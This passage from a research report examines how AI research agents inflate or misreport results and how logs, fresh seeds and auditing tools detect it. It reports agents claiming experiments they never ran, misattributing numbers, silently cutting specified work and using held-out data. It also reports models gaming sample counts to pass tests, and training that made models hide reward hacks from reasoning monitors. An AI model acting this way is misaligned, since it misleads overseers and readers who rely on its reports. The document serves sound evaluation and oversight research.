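All three CMA-ES finalists had led during the search but fell behind on the new seeds, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. A report based on the search scores would have recommended the wrong method, or at least claimed a difference that the new results did not support.

The winner's curse explains why some scores fell, but not why the random-search finalists' scores rose, since those finalists were also the best of 120. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty and that differences between processors may have added noise. He tested neither explanation, so the example is better evidence for rerunning winners than for any particular account of why their scores changed.

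He also used the scores on new seeds to choose one winner from each method, so selection could inflate those scores too, and they were no longer an independent check. In the final evaluation, with 20 further seeds, the random-search winner averaged 0.581 on the same two tasks, down from 0.632. The CMA-ES winner's average changed little, from 0.596 to 0.593.

### Counting the trials

The simplest remedy is to report *n*, the number of trials. A reader can then apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level by *n*. For an overall false-success rate of 5% across 100 trials, each trial needs a one-sided p-value below 0.0005. In the example with a true score of 70, a single run would have to score 73.3 to count as an improvement, instead of 71.6. The correction is also valid when the trials' results are correlated, although it is then stricter than necessary.

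The count should include every trial whose score the agent could have reported, including discarded edits and reruns of the same code. This is why the omission in GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up matters. Crashes that produced no score don't count. If the agent compared five metrics in each trial and could have reported any of them, it had up to five chances per trial to get a good result.

Even an accurate count of trials can miss some of the selection. In the minimum-wage example from Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent picks teenagers after seeing the data. If adults had shown the larger effect, it would have run a different analysis, which no trial log would contain because the agent never ran it.

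### Deciding when to stop

The number of trials run is also misleading if the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. Suppose an agent plans up to 100 trials but stops at trial 12, when an edit scores 2.5 standard errors above the baseline. A reader who corrects for 12 trials will underestimate the role of luck, because the agent would have continued if trial 12 had failed. The correction should use the 100 trials the agent was prepared to run.

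An agent that can run trials without limit will eventually get a false success. A useless edit scores at least 2.5 standard errors above a known baseline about once in 161 trials, so at five minutes per trial an agent would see one after about 13 hours on average. This is a good reason to give an overnight loop a fixed budget and record it before the run starts.

The same problem arises with seeds. An agent could run a few seeds, test for significance, and add more seeds if the result falls short. If it checks after each of ten equal batches with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of a false success at some point. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, models abused the number of samples to pass a statistical test, so Prime Intellect switched to a fixed number of seeds.

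### Keeping the test set out of reach

A harness can prevent selection on the test set by not calculating test scores until the agent has submitted its final version. This is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore the scores, because once a test score is in the trial log, any later decision may depend on it.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes agents that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The loop kept a full log of each search, and a final evaluation used data held back until the search was over. The paper argues that the log and the final evaluation together help separate robust improvements from those that fit only one sample.

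The held-back data must be large enough to give a useful estimate. Hu and Tang set aside 64 questions to score only the starting and current instructions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A reported gain of 4 points could therefore easily appear when there was no real improvement.

Holding data back makes the reported score less inflated, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better final version. Hu and Tang also tried splitting the selection questions in half, choosing the best version on one half and accepting it only if it also won on the other. Over whole runs, this did no better than keeping the version with the highest score. The split also leaves fewer questions for each decision.

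### Fresh seeds and the eight-seed rule

When most of the noise comes from training, the natural check is to rerun the winner with new seeds. In the earlier example, the best of 100 useless edits scored about 72.5. Its average over eight new seeds would be close to 70, with a standard error of about 0.35 points, which would expose the false gain. These eight reruns add only 8% to the compute used for the original 100 trials.

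Prime Intellect made a similar check part of its speedrun. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change. A fixed program then averaged the eight errors and accepted the claim only if the average was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. A recipe with a true error of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

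That is strong protection for one attempt, but these runs lasted for days and an agent could try repeatedly. If 100 such recipes each had an independent chance of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Prime Intellect could have brought the overall chance for 100 attempts back to one in a thousand by changing the threshold slightly, to about 3.2781, but this would have rejected some small real gains.

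The 9.5% figure is only a rough guide because Prime Intellect used the same eight seeds for every attempt. Similar recipes tend to do well or badly on the same seeds, so repeated attempts offer fewer independent chances than the calculation assumes. On the other hand, an agent that sees the eight results can adjust its recipe to suit those seeds. Using fresh seeds for each claim would prevent that adjustment, although each claim would still give the agent another chance at a lucky result.

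Selection also affects the comparison between models because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. If the typical 54-step gap between runs of the same model is a mean and the results are normally distributed, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of an average run at the time Prime Intellect chose it. The eight-seed rule supports the recipes, but someone who ran one of these models once should expect a worse result than the published record.

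Fresh seeds test a particular program, which may perform much better than other programs based on the same idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents short written descriptions of machine-learning ideas and had them write several independent programs for each. The researchers used one part of the data to choose the most promising idea and its best program. They then used other data to compare that program with 12 new programs based on the same description.

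The researchers did this with two kinds of agent, one limited to four calls to a language model and the other freer to read and edit files. The chosen programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points for the limited agent and 0.80 for the freer one. New programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35 points. Rerunning the same programs with new seeds would have revealed little of this gap, because between 69% and 83% of programs had exactly the same accuracy on all three seeds they tried.

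A few tasks account for most of the difference, and on a typical task the chosen program's advantage was only about 0.03 points. Still, someone who plans to reuse the agent's code needs to test it with new seeds and new data. Publishing the idea also requires testing a new implementation, preferably one written by an agent that hasn't seen the first.

### Whether failed trials still matter

Suppose an agent chooses a single winner, tests it once on new seeds and new data, and reports the outcome whatever it is. The confirmation score is then a fair estimate of that program's performance, whether the agent tried 100 edits beforehand or 10,000. For this one number, the agent doesn't need to log the trials that lost.

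A reader still needs a log to know that the agent ran only one confirmation. An agent could confirm ten candidates in turn and report only the one that passed, which would inflate the result again. The log must therefore include failed confirmations, even if it leaves out the earlier trials.

New seeds do not provide new data, so a version that suits the validation questions unusually well will keep doing so with every seed. Some fields can't easily collect more data. An economist studying a past recession cannot run it again, and holding back some of the existing data for validation leaves less for the analysis. In such cases, a full account of the search is one of the few protections against an inflated result.

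The failed trials also show how widely a confirmed result is likely to apply. Suppose an agent tries 20 learning rates, only one clearly improves the score, and the improvement survives confirmation. If the neighbouring values helped a little, a slightly different model will probably benefit from a similar setting. If they all lowered the score, the gain may depend on details of this set-up.

Finally, confirming a result can take a long time. In the slower of the two Amazon systems, a trial took up to 19 hours, so eight reruns in sequence could take more than six days. The failed trials allow a faster but rougher correction. Hu and Tang used the question-by-question results of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, to estimate how much of each winner's lead was real. With 16 questions, the winners' average measured lead was off by 5.0 points, and the correction reduced the error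 to 0.6 points. Estimates from a single run were much less precise, but they required no further training, only the saved results of the rejected versions.

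## What final reports leave out or get wrong

Choosing the best of many trials makes a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Agents also make false statements in reports, and these are harder to correct. A reader who knows the number of trials can estimate how much selection inflated a score, but can't calculate the correct value from a number that the agent copied from the wrong file.

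### Four reporting faults

The table gives an example of each fault. The example of omitted trials comes from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. The others come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who examined papers that agents wrote for a science benchmark.

| Fault | What the agent reported | What the agent had done |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted trials | Its best result on each dataset | Repeated nearly identical training runs, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention |
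| Undisclosed change of method | An "identical schedule" in every condition | Used different schedules |
| Number attached to the wrong trial | A fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method | Measured 0.9992 for the baseline |
| Work claimed but never done | Results from ten seeds | Ran nine seeds |

(*Fidelity* measures how close a simulated quantum state is to the correct one.)

Some of these faults do much more harm than others. Running nine seeds instead of ten barely affects a result, but presenting the baseline's score as the new method's could reverse a paper's conclusion. The faults can also overlap. One agent reported 400 *epochs* (passes through the training data) when its logs contained only 320, so it both departed from its stated method and claimed work it never did.

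A reader needs a log of every trial to find an omitted one. They can detect a change of method by comparing the paper with the code, and work that never happened by checking for missing output files. A number from the wrong trial is easier to overlook because it does appear in the files.

### Undisclosed datasets

Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 occasionally generated synthetic data, or used only part of the data they were given, and didn't mention this in their papers.

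Either choice can be sensible while an agent is debugging its code, but a reader who doesn't know about it will misjudge the result. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points with the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues supplied, but 1.8 points with 500, so a 2-point improvement that would be convincing on the full set could easily be chance on the smaller one.

Undisclosed synthetic data could mislead readers even more. In some tests, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct answers at random, so no method could be expected to score above 80%. A system that switched to its own clean data without disclosing it could score 95% and seem to beat the theoretical limit.

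They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only flattering metrics, but the systems sometimes replaced the metric in their instructions with a different one.

### Into the Unknown

The largest test of agents' research reports so far is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It uses 15 open research problems collected from ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up, unpublished as far as they knew, to one of their own papers and set out the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

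The problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields, but an agent can work on all of them with code alone. About half are exploratory. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Unlike in Karpathy's loop, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, and often has no single score to improve.

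Nine agents attempted every problem, which gave 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. It also received a detailed specification that included rules of conduct, such as that every number in its own paper must trace to a log entry. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it and prompted it to review its work, up to five times. The agent then submitted its paper, code and logs.

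A submission had to meet three conditions:

- *Integrity*: the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims.
- *Completeness*: the agent has supplied everything the specification required.
- *Sufficiency*: the work reaches the standard the scientist set.

GPT-6 Astra judged each condition against a list of specific questions. It graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

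No submission met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. Only three agents had any submission that passed it. The running times in the table come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

| Agent | Passed integrity, of 15 | Integrity criteria passed | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5.3 |
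| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 |

The results on the other conditions were worse still. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard.

The integrity check is strict, because one failed criterion fails the whole submission. With about 18 criteria per submission, an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass them all about 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues also counted submissions that passed at least 90% of the criteria. This raised the number of passing submissions to 13 of 15 for GPT-6 Astra, and to 9 each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had none, so a single failed criterion cannot explain their failures.

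The benchmark has no human baseline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Some human research would surely fail the integrity check too, but nobody has measured how much.

The agents also ran in different harnesses, and for some Claude agents the harness's completion check failed to run much more often than for others. Part of the gap between agents may therefore come from the software around the models.

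### What the judge found wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven types. A submission can count towards several.

| Failure | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| The agent claimed work it had not completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |
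| The agent misreported baseline results | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed the judge's verdicts and concluded that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, and that overt cheating was rare. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code 52% of the time, and hard-coded results 1% of the time. Their conclusion seems broadly right, but they also describe leaks from the test set as very rare, whereas Lee and colleagues count 23 submissions, about one in six, that used held-out data during development.

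The criteria on selective reporting also failed rarely, only 5% of the time, but this figure probably undercounts omitted trials because a judge can find one only if it left some record. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of the files or records that the specification required, such as training logs for each seed and records of what the agent had attempted.

### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, which is a reason to doubt the scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

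Both judges found the fewest faults in submissions by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of the judges came from a rival of OpenAI, so favouritism is less likely to explain GPT-6 Astra's success.

| Agents' developer | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
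| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 submissions this could be chance. The sample also deliberately included submissions that had passed, so doubling the original 21 passes to 42 would not give a valid estimate for the whole benchmark.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that it reflects real differences of judgement, because each judge was consistent when it regraded the same submission. But Claude Opus 5.5 regraded only four submissions more than once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, it gave the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for only 69% of 52 submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude is still probably more lenient, because it marked 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria as failed on average across the 30 submissions.

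Nobody has established which judge agrees more closely with a human expert on integrity. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read some of the papers, and the automated grading matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its research goal. This supports the automated grading of the science, but a scientist reading a paper would not usually notice that the logs contained nine seeds instead of ten.

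### Checks that missed the problem

Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions to see how the failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent was too easily satisfied by its own checks. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying another approach. In 21, it reduced the specified work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

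Claude Fable 5 made the first kind of mistake on a quantum computing problem. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished, using the list in the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete because its list omitted the four missing runs, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

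An agent can therefore wrongly report a complete set of experiments without noticing the error. Asking it to check again would not help if it reran the same program. A person or another agent would have to compare the results with the original plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to improve a model of the forces between metal atoms. Its method beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data, but not when fitted to all of it. The method also missed a target for learning from less data and performed worse on all three additional metals. The agent acknowledged these results and wrote the paper around them.

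Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, and a scientist who wanted a better method would agree. But it is much better reporting than hiding the failures. The benchmark's sufficiency condition can penalise an accurate negative result when the scientist asked for an improvement. The lack of a fully successful submission is therefore poor evidence about honesty, and the separate integrity results are better evidence.

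### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched the agents' files by hand for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the result of something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run. They could not find the remaining 6.

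Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample included too many numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but belong elsewhere, which they call *misattribution*.

Several of their examples look like ordinary clerical errors:

- An agent reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different experiment.
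- An agent reported an average over three seeds, but the number came from a single seed.
- An agent reported an error of 0.144 for a control condition, but had measured it for a different version of the model.

In another case, an agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57. The only match in the files was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds. The agent might have copied the wrong line. The match could also be a coincidence, if the agent calculated 1.57 without saving it or made it up.

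Such coincidences are common in large collections of results. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 87% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would often match something too, and a person checking it could mistake it for a misattributed one. The four-in-five estimate is good evidence of where unsupported numbers appear, but much weaker evidence of how the agents came to report them.

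A number can also be "not found" without the agent having invented it. The agent may have quoted an earlier paper, or calculated a percentage while writing without saving the calculation. A later trial may have overwritten the file. Of the six numbers Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not find, some came from earlier literature, some seemed to be unsaved calculations and some had no apparent source. The researchers did not classify any of them as fabricated because they could not tell from the files alone.

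The trace might settle the question of intent if it contained the step where the agent read or calculated the number. Intent matters when deciding how to fix an agent, but either way, a wrong number misleads readers who rely on it.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two members of the team independently labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 45, though neither was an outside expert. When the first of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 5 labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels, if anything, understated the agents' errors.

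### Do longer runs produce worse reports?

In *Into the Unknown*, longer runs had lower integrity scores. Submissions that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, and those that failed took 9.2. The agents with the best integrity scores were also among the fastest, so the gap could come from differences between agents rather than from agents reporting less accurately the longer they work alone.

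Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate the two with a regression:

*R* = β₀ + β₁ log *h* + α(agent) + γ(problem) + ε

Here *R* is the percentage of integrity criteria that a submission passed and *h* is the length of the run in hours. The terms α and γ let each agent and each problem have its own typical score, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₁ measures how the score changes with running time.

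| Differences taken into account | β₁ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.21 | 1.28 | Below 0.001 |
| Between agents | −0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Between agents and between problems | −0.61 | 1.12 | 0.59 |

If log is the natural logarithm, the first estimate means that doubling the running time is associated with a 3.6-point drop in the integrity score. When the regression controls for agent and problem, the drop shrinks to 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 1.9 points to a rise of about 1.1. There is therefore no sign in the data that longer runs make a given agent's reports much worse, but a modest effect is possible.

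Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They ranked submissions by running time and by score, and among submissions from the same agent, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of steps the agent took made no clear difference either.

These results are only partly reassuring. The agents decided when to stop, so a run might be long because the agent did extra checking or because it failed repeatedly. Most runs lasted only hours, and reports might get worse in runs that last several days. Nobody supervised any of the runs, so we cannot tell from the regression whether supervision would have improved them.

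### Why agents misreport their work

None of these studies directly tested the causes of reporting faults, but they do help to narrow them down.

One likely cause is lost context. An agent often writes its paper hours after running the experiments, when the harness has condensed most of the earlier text. It then has to work out from file names and short labels which number belongs to which trial. The misattributed fidelity of 0.9992 appeared in the files as `final_fid`, a label that doesn't show the result came from the baseline. More descriptive labels and automatic insertion of numbers from the result files into the paper would help. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that automatic insertion would prevent most of the misattribution they found.

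Lost context can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were the main cause, an agent's longer runs should contain noticeably more errors, but the two analyses of running time found no clear sign of this. Claude Fable 5's completion check was also already wrong when the agent wrote it, before there was anything to forget.

Another possible cause is a reward for papers that look finished. If a grader reads only the paper, a false claim to have run ten seeds scores as well as a true one and takes less computing. Training or prompting an agent to satisfy such a grader could therefore encourage false claims. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results on about 80% of tasks. They warn that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran its experiments as described.

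In *Into the Unknown*, the agents had to submit a paper whether or not the research had worked, and they knew that a judge would inspect their code and logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 problems under these conditions, so pressure to produce a paper does not make misreporting inevitable. The pressure may still affect some models more than others, depending on how their developers trained them.

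Training can also discourage disclosure directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes, as an example, a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google analysed the run, which was not used for any released model, to see how this pressure affected reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a good score).

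During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, these figures imply about four times as many silent hacks at the end of training as at the start. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was not visible. This suggests pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, although the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

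Google's result concerns reasoning, but a similar penalty could plausibly affect final reports too. Suppose a grader lowers an agent's score whenever its report mentions a failed trial or a departure from the plan. The agent can improve its score by doing better research, but leaving these out of the report is much easier. A better grader would penalise the shortcut itself, and more heavily if the agent had failed to disclose it.

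Such training would also make traces less useful to investigators. The InnovationEval transcripts were revealing because both agents commented openly on their reruns. An agent trained not to write such comments could do the same reruns without mentioning them. The reruns would still appear in the trial log if the harness, rather than the agent, recorded them.

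## Checking a report against its logs

A reader who has only an agent's final paper can look for contradictions within it, such as a table that doesn't match the abstract. Someone who also has the logs and code can count the trials, see which data the agent used and trace where a number came from. These records are long, though, so they help only if a person or program can find the problem in them.

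### An audit with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how much the records help, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. They assembled 200 research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. Half of the projects in each set had the fault.

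The auditor had to decide whether each project had the fault in question. In one condition it received the task description, the paper and some rules for detecting the fault. In the other it also received the code and logs. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
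|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did little better than chance with the paper alone. The records helped with every fault, but the test's design probably exaggerates the benefit. Data leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no sign of the leakage, so an accuracy near 50% was inevitable without the records.

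Post-hoc selection is probably a fairer test, because the two systems already did it without having the fault planted. Accuracy improved less for this fault, from 53.5% to 70%. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but the test they name (Fisher's exact test) gives about 0.001 for these two accuracies, which still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### What the auditor's errors would mean

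Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers by AI agents, and in 100 of them the agent selected its results by test score. At the error rates in the table, an auditor with logs and code would flag 67 of those 100 papers and 243 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. If the auditor had only the papers, that figure would be 12%, barely above the 10% expected from picking papers at random.

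A flag would therefore be a reason for a person to look more closely, but a poor reason to reject a paper. A clean verdict would not rule out the fault either, since 33 of the 690 cleared papers, or about 5%, would have it, compared with 10% of all the papers.

These numbers depend on how common the fault is. If half of the papers had it, 71% of the flags would be correct. The numbers also depend on the auditor, which was a May 2025 preview of a fast, inexpensive model. A current model would probably do better, although agents' projects have also become longer.

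Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their results support this requirement, but not letting an auditor this inaccurate decide which papers to accept.

### A program that traces numbers

A program can check some things more reliably if the check is narrower. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that searches for the result behind each number in an agent's paper. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files, and a person can see how it reached that answer.

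It isn't enough to check that a number exists somewhere in the files, because misattributed numbers exist there too. The program therefore compares the words around each number as well:

1. **Extract the numbers.** The program collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It also saves each number's context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in ordinary text, or the row label, column heading and caption in a table.
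2. **Index the result files.** It lists the numbers in the agent's machine-written files, with their labels, column headings and file names. It leaves out code and notes, because a number that the agent typed is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the values.** A result matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. For percentages, 0.0804 matches 8.04%. The program then sets aside matches from bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements.
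4. **Score the context.** It measures how many words the number's context shares with that of each matching result, and keeps the highest score.
5. **Compare with decoys.** It repeats the process with ten slightly wrong numbers, made by moving the last decimal place up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.
6. **Return a verdict.** The number is *certified* if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It is *untraced* if no result is left after the third step, and *unattributed* if there is a match but the score fails either test.

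The score in the fourth step is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words attached to the matching result. The numerator is the number of words they share. The denominator grows with the length of the contexts, to correct for the fact that long passages share a few words with almost anything.

For example, suppose a sentence has 9 different words that count, the result's label has 4, and they share 3. Together they have 10 different words, so the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If the sentence had 20 such words and still shared 3 with the label, the score would be 3/(√21 × √20), or about 0.15.

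The decoys protect against coincidence. If a file contains hundreds of similar results with similar labels, a wrong number could easily match one of them and get a good score. The program calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

and requires *p* to be at most 0.1. If no decoy ties with or beats the real number, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single tie raises it to 0.18, and the number fails.

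### Two worked examples

One agent's paper reported that the half-chain entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two results in the agent's files matched this number. The better match was 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a context score of 0.38. The decoys ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high. The program certified the number, and the people who checked it by hand agreed.

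Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that worked from raw sensor data. Round numbers like this are common in research files, and 24 entries matched. The best match was a training setting, not a result, and it scored 0.11, so the program left the number unattributed. The people who checked the number found that it came from the wrong source.

The program got the second example right by only 0.01, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the verdict. But the researchers set the threshold before anyone had labelled any numbers, so they could not have chosen it to produce the right answer.

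### How far to trust the program

The researchers checked the program against their own labels for 211 reported results. The program certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) came from the right source. This includes a separate sample they drew after fixing the rules, in which 27 of 29 certified numbers were right.

The samples deliberately contained many certified numbers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the program can certify only 23% of reported results. Most of the rest are correct too. In the separate sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers came from the right source. An uncertified number therefore still needs checking, but treating it as false would usually be a mistake.

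The researchers examined 37 correct numbers that the program had failed to certify. In 18 cases, another entry scored higher than the true source. In 13, the score fell just short of the threshold, often because the sentence reported several numbers. In the other 6, a decoy scored as well as the real number, as can happen in a large table of similar results.

They also gave the same task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model received each number in context, along with the program's three best matches, and judged whether the number came from the right source. The table covers 129 results that the researchers had not used to adjust any of the methods, and 94 of them came from the right source.

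| Method | Accepted | Correctly accepted | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Claim checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Claim checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Searching for the number anywhere in the files is almost useless as a check, because it accepts nearly every number. The program and Claude were equally reliable when they accepted a number, with 89% of accepted numbers supported. But Claude accepted far more numbers, so it also accepted more of the 53 unsupported ones among all 211 results, 19 compared with the program's 7.

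The two methods work best together. Requiring both to accept a number keeps all 51 of the program's correct certifications and removes five of its six errors. Claude can also help sort the numbers the program doesn't certify, since 80% of those Claude accepted were correct.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the 135 submissions to the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The averages for the other seven agents ranged from 8% to 17%.

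Claude Opus 5.5 did well in the benchmark's integrity check, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The benchmark's judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each submission. Claude may have reported its headline results correctly and been less careful with the rest, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

The differences between agents are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because some agents' files may also be easier for the program to read. The researchers argue against this because, in their labelled samples, the program certified 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable results and 49% of the other agents'. But they had aimed for certified numbers to make up about 40% of the sample from every submission, which would make the two figures similar even if the program worked much better on some agents' files.

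### Reviewing the paper or the files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews of whole papers made with and without access to the code and logs. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers in a set-up called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, which they could open but not change, so they could not alter the evidence by accident.

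Two of the researchers also examined each paper together and recorded whether its results and methods matched the files.

| Agent | Score out of 10, text alone | Score out of 10, with files | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Judged on the text alone, Claude Code scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and half a point higher than Codex. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when the reviewers had the files.

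The two groups of reviewers had different software and instructions as well as different access to the files, so some of the drop in scores may mean that the second group was harsher. The scores were also a crude way to detect mismatches. Kimi Code's papers had more than twice as many mismatches as Claude Code's, but its score fell by almost the same amount.

The text-only reviewer was not very good at judging human papers either. On average, it scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

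### Running the referees' objections

A reviewer can also check the data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents shared their papers, reviewed each other's work and set up their own journal.

The journal's referees read only the text. In one test they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly described the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the repeated objections may have been fair, since disclosing a weakness doesn't always remove it, but an editor could still learn very little from whether a referee had objected.

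A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

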